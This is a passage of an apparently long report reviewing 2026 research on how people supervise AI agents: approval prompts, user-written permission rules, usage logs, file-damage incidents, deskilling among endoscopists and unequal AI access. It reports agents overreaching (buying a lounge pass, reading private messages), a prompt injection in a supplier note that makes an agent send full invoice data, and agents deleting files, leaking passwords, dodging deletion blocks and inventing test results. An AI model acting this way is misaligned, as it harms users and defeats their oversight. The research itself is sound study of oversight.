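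### Checking finished work

Many people will want to leave an agent running and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that uses a web browser. The agent records its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each of the three studies had 12 participants. All were employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents, so lay users would probably do worse.

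In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

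The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done, but an agent can carry out reasonable steps incorrectly.

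Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the new interface and half with the original record. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

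| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but not more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from cases where the AI's answer was right, which participants using the original record had sometimes rejected. Participants who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new interface, but the size of this increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors in each condition.

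One possible cause is that the interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when that record was false. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, but the mistake was elsewhere.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 participants who oversaw agents' work on code. They tested the code and looked over its results, but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The study therefore distinguishes between feeling that one is overseeing an agent, doing things that look like oversight, and catching the agent's errors. A household user could likewise spend ten minutes checking an agent's arithmetic in a holiday budget and not notice that it booked the wrong week.

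### When people step in

A user who watches an agent live can correct it before it finishes. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 20 people supervised an agent this way. The participants were aged 20 to 30 and familiar with AI agents. Each did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own. A browser extension highlighted each action the agent proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

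People stepped in for three main reasons:

- **Errors:** the agent chose the wrong item, acted too early or got stuck repeating itself.
- **Preferences:** the agent ignored a requirement, or the user had never mentioned it. Some people realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw what the agent was about to buy.
- **Difficult websites:** the agent couldn't manage a menu or a page that failed to load. Some users also took over beforehand to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

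The second reason is a problem for users who want to give an agent complete instructions and leave. People often discover what they want by watching the agent work, so a user who comes back after it has bought something finds out too late.

People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the set tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. Huq and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how they shared control. "Hands-off" users never stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then usually finished the job themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often, while "collaborative" users made short corrections earlier and handed control back. The groups describe how often people acted, not how many errors they caught, so a hands-off user may have had an agent that made no mistakes or may have missed every mistake it made.

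Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would want to step in, so that the agent could ask only then. Sixteen people who tried such an agent, four of them from the original group, rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier version. But the best general model recognised only about 22% of the steps at which people had intervened, so an agent relying on it would have stayed silent at most of those steps. Users might have liked the agent partly because it interrupted them less.

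In the robot-driving experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and expert operators, who waited until closer to the point of failure. The novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stalled or was close to a wall. Software agents often give no such sign. For example, an agent buying the wrong product moves through the website as smoothly as one buying the right product.

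Experienced people don't always watch agents closely either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey, found that software practitioners watch an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are.

### Approving each action or setting rules

Few people will watch an agent all day, but they could respond to approval prompts, let another AI model screen the agent's actions, or decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared these three designs in a study of 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry. These participants were closer to lay users than the technology workers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies were.

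Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent sorted out an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finalized plans for a trip. The day's goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals. They included buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had already let eight actions through, and participants decided on the other ten. The third group first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

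| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. They individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

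It isn't clear why they approved so many. The 67% is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt, so those who answered were more permissive. But the last row of the table includes everyone and still shows more overreach with users' own rules. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that any action reaching them has already passed a check, but the experiment didn't test this.

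The gap between the first and third groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the second and third could be. Yan also added 19 people to the third group after random assignment ended. The results were similar among the 94 people who took part before that.

The second group's results count against relying on the human as the final safeguard. The reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three of the 11 actions that the day required. Blocking everything it flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but also those three useful actions. The people who reviewed the flagged overreach approved nearly half of it.

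Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if a reasonable person might welcome it. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed it. Excluding that call, approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the order of the three designs stays the same.

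Participants reported feeling in control to about the same high degree in all three groups, despite the weaker protection in the third.

### A request to read private messages

The last action of the simulated day was also overreach. The screen described it as "Read your private messages" and had buttons to allow or deny it. An icon opened the technical name of the tool the agent wanted to use, which would mean nothing to most people. By then, someone in the first group had answered 17 other prompts, at an average of about eight seconds each.

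To decide well, the user needed to know whether anything they had asked for depended on the messages, what the agent would do with what it read, and whether refusing would spoil the trip plans. Nothing they had asked for depended on the messages, since the agent had found the trip confirmations in the inbox that morning and every action the day required had already come up. Refusing would have done no harm, but nobody can undo an agent's reading of a private message.

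A user with some AI fluency might have thought to ask, "What do you need them for?", but the two buttons offered no way to ask.

Of the people who approved every action, 12 out of 34 let the agent read the messages. With automated review, 19 out of 44 did, and in the group with rules, 19 out of 35 (54%) did. In the group with rules, two people had chosen "do it automatically" for private information and ten had chosen "never". The other 23 saw the prompt, and 17 of them approved.

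Before the simulated day began, participants had answered a question about almost the same situation, in which an assistant wanted to fill in some details by reading their private messages, "which you didn't ask it to touch". The later prompt left out that quoted clause, which contains the most useful fact for the decision. Across all the overreach actions, people in the rules group received 56 prompts about things they had earlier said the agent should never do, and approved 24 of them. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, while others may have needed the reminder.

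A "never" rule would have stopped the agent from reading private information without blocking any action needed that day, but people had to choose their rules before they knew that. "Never" rules for the other kinds of action blocked 11 useful actions across the group.

Real products would add another source of error, because software would have to work out which rule applies to which tool, something Yan did by hand in the experiment. When Yan had a language model do this for 120 tools, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

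### What an approval prompt leaves out

A permission prompt can describe the next action accurately and still mislead the user, because the danger may come from an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a careful user could approve the request without realizing that it sends the full data against their instructions.

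To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four displays, so there were 240 decisions per display and 960 in all.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
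| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instruction and a log of every step added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth display put the user's original instruction at the top. In the invoice case, it also showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", but left the user to judge whether that broke the instruction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth display than with the third, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

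Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as people who saw only a short description. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two fuller displays.

The volunteers also saw summaries that were always correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested software that would produce such summaries in practice, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let the software block one agent's actions by itself, the number of malicious runs that ended in harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate runs completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The attacks were scripted and the software had a full record of what the agent had done, so a real product would probably do less well. Still, the software stopped most of the attacks without human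 attention, which suggests having people review only the cases where it is unsure.

This kind of protection works only if the user has stated the restriction. The software can check whether an instruction like "summary totals only" is being followed. The woman renewing her car insurance never told her agent that her son must stay on the policy, so a display that repeated her instructions would not have reminded her of him.

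### Planted errors and watchful participants

All the participants in these experiments knew that their job was to supervise. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked theirs directly whether each answer was correct. Someone using an agent for a chore at home may not think of themselves as its supervisor.

Errors were also far more common than they would be with a product that people kept using. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe, and people using the best display behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about eight of the ten but also refuse about 140 legitimate requests. Few customers would put up with that for long. They would probably learn that requests are nearly always harmless and approve more of them, including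 the unsafe ones. Only usage records can show how often people approve real requests.

The lack of real consequences could bias the results either way. Yan's participants might have guarded their own bank records more carefully than imaginary ones, or been more willing to take a risk for a trip they really wanted. They also used the system for about 11 minutes, which is too short to tell whether, after a month of prompts, someone who chose "ask me first" on the first day would replace it with a firmer rule or just press "allow" faster.

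## Records of how people use deployed AI tools

Chat transcripts and logs of agents' actions avoid some of the problems with experiments. They record people doing their own work, with no planted errors to find, and some of these people have used the same tool hundreds of times. But there are no right answers worked out beforehand, so researchers have to judge from the record whether a task went well.

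### How researchers read the records

Researchers have far too many conversations to read themselves, so they have a language model read each one and answer fixed questions about it, such as whether the user checked a fact. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several such studies, in which Claude labels people's conversations with Claude. To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers see totals for groups of users, not the transcripts.

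Outsiders can't compare these labels with the conversations, and Anthropic sells the product and chooses what to publish. When the company compared some labels with automatic logs, more than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or changing code also showed code changes in the logs. This is good evidence for the simpler labels, but no log records whether a user was a novice.

The people in these records are mostly early adopters, and many work in software. They also chose how to use the tools, so if people who question an AI system's answers get better results, the questioning may be the cause, or those people may differ in some other way.

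### Knowing the task and knowing how to code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

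The rating applies to the task, not the person's profession. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile accounts, and notice a month-end case that the script gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The scale therefore measures something close to domain expertise.

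The strictest measure of a good result was "verified success". Claude had to judge that the user had achieved their goal, and the transcript had to contain firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user confirming the work was right. A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence of a problem, such as an error or repeated attempts at the same thing. A user "gave up" if a session hit trouble and failed without producing any code.

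| | Novices | Higher-rated users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The last column covers users rated intermediate or above, except in the bottom row, where it covers everyone above novice. The figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and account for whether the user worked in software.

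Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so users seem to need a working grasp of the task more than mastery of it. Novices also tended to get stuck on easier problems. By Anthropic's rough estimate of what a freelancer would charge, the tasks where experts had trouble were worth about twice as much as those where novices did.

A background in programming made much less difference than knowing the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success.

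This is encouraging for lay users. The woman renewing her car insurance would probably gain more from learning what an excess is than from a programming course. But accountants and lawyers who use Claude Code have chosen a tool built for programmers, so they are probably more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues.

Claude's labeling may also explain part of the link between expertise and success. Asking for tests can raise a user's expertise rating, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because novices also did worse on the looser measure, which doesn't require such evidence.

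Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended. A user's own confirmation counts as evidence, so a faulty program could appear as a verified success if the user was pleased with it. The woman's £540 insurance policy could have appeared as one too if she had typed "great, thanks" after the agent bought it.

Experts got better results without controlling every step. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who know their subject seem to supervise mostly by saying what they want and recognising whether they got it.

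### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied skill with AI instead of knowledge of the task. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations per month from May 2023 to July 2025, about 27,000 in all. Their main analysis excludes about 6,000 that came from a widely copied recipe for writing image prompts and from what seems to have been a chatbot in a gaming group.

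Claude rated the user's fluency in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal. It looked for 17 kinds of fluent behaviour, such as refining a request over several messages, and seven kinds that suggest a lack of fluency, such as passively accepting an answer. Three language models then noted signs of good or bad quality in each conversation, and a final model used their notes to decide whether something had failed and whether the failure was visible. This table shows the results per 100 conversations, calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

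| | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failures only | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failures only | 14 | 21 |
| Both kinds | 12 | 1 |

Fluent users ran into more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for task complexity, conversation length and other factors, fluent users were more likely to have a conversation without any failure. WildChat was free, so this advantage did not come from paying for a better model.

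Fluent users usually reacted when something went wrong, and they were more likely to rescue at least part of the task. Among the least fluent users, about 86% of failures were invisible. In one common pattern, the AI confidently gives false information and the user accepts it. In another, the AI gives a plausible answer to a slightly different question, much as the insurance agent found a cheaper policy for a smaller family.

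However, fluent users still had an invisible failure in about 26 of every 100 conversations, compared with about 21 for the least fluent, counting conversations with both kinds of failure. Fluent users had harder tasks, so this doesn't mean that they were less observant. But even people who question and refine a chatbot's answers seem to miss something in about a quarter of their conversations.

A failure is "invisible" if the transcript shows no sign that the user noticed it. That would include a case where someone saw that an answer was useless and closed the window, and conversations that just stopped were typical of the least fluent users. The measures of fluency and visibility also overlap, because objecting to a bad answer raises a user's fluency rating and makes the failure visible.

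The ratings apply to conversations, so a skilled person who asks one quick question and leaves might be rated as minimally fluent. The newest model in the sample was GPT-4.1-mini, which was old by late 2026. Newer models probably fail less often on the same tasks, but that is little evidence of whether users would notice the remaining failures.

The share of highly fluent conversations stayed low throughout the 27 months, while the share with minimal fluency grew. Individual users may still have improved, since the trend could be due to new people joining. But it suggests that a company can't count on its typical user becoming skilled just because chatbots have been around longer.

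### Work that looks finished

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Claude recorded whether each contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with using AI well. In 12.3% of the conversations, the AI produced an output such as a document, program or interactive tool.

People gave the AI more careful direction in this work than in other conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they questioned the result less. They were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask the AI to explain its reasoning.

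One explanation is that a polished document looks finished, so people see less reason to question it. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen for an app, and that people may check the work elsewhere. The conversation doesn't show whether someone later runs a program or shows a draft to a colleague. The drops are small, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

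Users who kept refining their request were 5.6 times as likely to question the AI's reasoning as users who didn't. Anthropic therefore recommends treating the first answer as a starting point. The advice is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show that a longer conversation makes people more critical, because people who are already critical have more reason to continue.

In this sample, 85.7% of conversations involved some refinement. However, Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges, and it says its users that week probably included many early adopters. The share is presumably lower among people who ask one question and act on the answer.

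### Approving more and interrupting more

Experience with an agent changes how people supervise it. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared people who had used it for different lengths of time:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acted without asking for any approval | about 20% | over 40% |
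| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds. In the comparison of automatic approval, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had completed 750. In the comparison of interruptions, newer users had completed about ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. This fits the study of web agents by Huq and colleagues, in which some users made short corrections and then handed control back to the agent.

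Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than greater vigilance. Beginners can refuse an action when the prompt appears, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input from them. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. So only some interruptions were attempts to correct an error, and the records can't show how many errors passed without one.

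The comparison is also between different people, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, which few people will do with a household agent.

Software is also easier to supervise than many other kinds of work, because users can test a program before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift away from step-by-step approval may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A household user who turned off approval prompts without learning what to watch for would lose a safeguard without replacing it.

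Agents can also stop on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Anthropic didn't measure how often the questions prevented a mistake.

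Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. People may have been less involved in complex tasks, where an agent has more chances to go wrong, because approving each of many steps takes too long.

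Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit commercially from not having such a rule, but other evidence also suggests that approval prompts offer limited protection. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, though they may do so because they are tired of reviewing requests or because the large majority are harmless.

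### When agents damage files

Some failures that users did not prevent appear in public complaints. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described either a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

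The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. They found that user review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. A few reports involved both.

Uninformative permission prompts can look ordinary. One was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which resembles a routine installation command, but approving it allowed whatever code the file contained to run. Even an expert would have had to open the file to know what they were approving, so the problem is partly the prompt's design and not only the user's inattention.

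Automatic approval can also begin as a reasonable convenience. One person turned off the protection against deleting files so that an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 cases don't show whether automatic approval makes damage more likely. They make up 28% of the reports, and in Anthropic's data people used automatic approval in roughly 20% to 40% of sessions. This comparison is very rough because the two sources cover different products and periods. To measure the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions ended without damage under each setting.

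Zhong and colleagues also found causes other than the user. The model's own mistakes or manipulation by an attacker contributed to 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to 218. For example, an agent blocked from deleting a file with one command could often use another, so a user might have set a sensible restriction and still lost the file.

Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the reports gave the relevant details:

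- **Noticing:** 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% did not notice. The last group came from security researchers' reports, mostly of agents secretly leaking passwords or similar data.
- **The agent's response:** in 68% of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results.
- **Recovery:** 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% was easy to undo.

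The 83% is probably much too high for agents in general. Unnoticed errors are undercounted, as they were in the incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted, and a missing folder is easier to spot than a missing driver on an insurance policy.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. While the agent works, the system asks the user only about sensitive files. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents that could see the effects of their commands detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The design gives users a chance to judge an agent's work before the damage is permanent, though it doesn't make them better at judging it. It works for files because a computer can keep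 the old version, but it wouldn't help with an email or a payment that had already gone out.

### Whether people lose skill

Chat records can't show whether people become worse at doing a task without AI. Some hospitals can measure this because they record what doctors find in each examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used such records from four Polish clinics to test whether automation erodes skill.

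In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics in one study introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

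Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

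Experts have raised several objections to the study. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier or more tired doctors might miss more growths, and the clinics may also have changed their routines in ways the study did not measure. Osmani also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a real skill, rather than change their habits, in three months.

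The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because some of the extra examinations may have replaced screening appointments instead of adding to the doctors' work. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The change may also have brought in different kinds of patient, which could itself have affected how many adenomas there were to find.

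The fall was largest at the clinic that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to drop back by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. These were rare in both periods, so this is weak evidence that the doctors still caught the most dangerous growths.

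In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it differently. They think doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They compare this "skill reallocation" to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and consider it safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The original study didn't measure where doctors focused, so it can't confirm this account. Budzyń and colleagues replied to these and other critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

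Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did not find the same loss in a larger Norwegian trial (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

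| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but largely because the three doctors who started with the lowest rates did few of the later examinations. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the difference almost disappeared. So there was no clear evidence that AI had taught them anything or made them worse. Experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

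The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish result would look more like a lapse in attention than a loss of skill, and the risk would fall on people who use AI on and off, as most chatbot users do.

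The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the fall in Poland. Neither study followed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and researchers would need one to measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established way to prevent it.

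Both studies also concern specialists who already had a skill they could lose, working in clinics that already record how much they detect. A household that lets an AI agent handle its insurance has no record of how many bad policies it used to spot, so it would have no figures to show that it was getting worse at spotting them.

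## Unequal access to knowledge and to capable systems

Usage records cover only people who use AI tools, and about half of US adults never use a chatbot. People who never use AI get no practice with it, though a bank or landlord may still use it to make decisions about them. Among users, some can direct and question AI much better than others, and those who don't know how it fails may accept its mistakes. Some users also have access to a much better model, so people with a weaker one may get worse results even when they use it well.

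### Who uses AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the Pew Research Center's February survey by group. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) does the same for people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union.

| | Americans who ever use a chatbot, 2026 | EU residents who used generative AI in the previous three months, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
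| Everyone | 49% | 33% |
| Youngest group (18–29 in the US, 16–24 in the EU) | 66% | 64% |
| Oldest group (65 and over in the US, 65–74 in the EU) | 23% | 7% |
| Men | 50% | 35% |
| Women | 47% | 30% |
| Upper income | 66% | – |
| Lower income | 41% | – |
| High level of education | – | 49% |
| Medium level of education | – | 26% |
| Low level of education | – | 22% |

Age makes the biggest difference in both places. It also affects the European figures for education, because the group with the least schooling includes teenagers who are still at school and use AI heavily. Among adults who have finished their education, the gap is probably wider than the table suggests. This may also explain why Ireland is the only EU country in Euronews's (2026) analysis where people with little education use AI the most. Euronews also found that the richest households use AI the most in 22 EU countries.

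American men and women are now almost equally likely to use chatbots, whereas in 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely to use them. Men are still more likely to use them daily (27%, compared with 20% of women).

Many people choose not to use AI tools. In the EU, 64% of non-users said their main reason was not needing them, while 14% weren't sure how to use them and 9% hadn't known about them. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where six in ten non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason and fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use the tools. But people can't easily judge whether they need a chatbot if they don't know what it can do, so some of this lack of interest may come from lack of knowledge.

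Differences between countries are larger still. In Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in each quarter. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 18.8% for the world, 33.0% for the United States, 64.3% for Singapore and over 70% for the United Arab Emirates, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with the Global South:

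| | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes this gap as widening. It is widening in percentage points but has hardly changed in proportion, and in the second quarter use grew slightly faster in the South.

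Microsoft's estimates are better for comparing countries than for judging how many people use AI. The company starts with data sent back by its own products, then adjusts for the devices people own and how many people are online. Its estimate for the United States in early 2026 was 31.3%, far below the 49% in Pew's survey. Part of the difference is that Pew asked whether people ever used a chatbot, while Microsoft counted use within three months. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people own a computer that runs Microsoft's software.

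Some causes are outside users' control. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supplies, poor internet connections and shortages of data and skills. Language matters too. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to AI getting better at Asian languages, and reports some of the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan.

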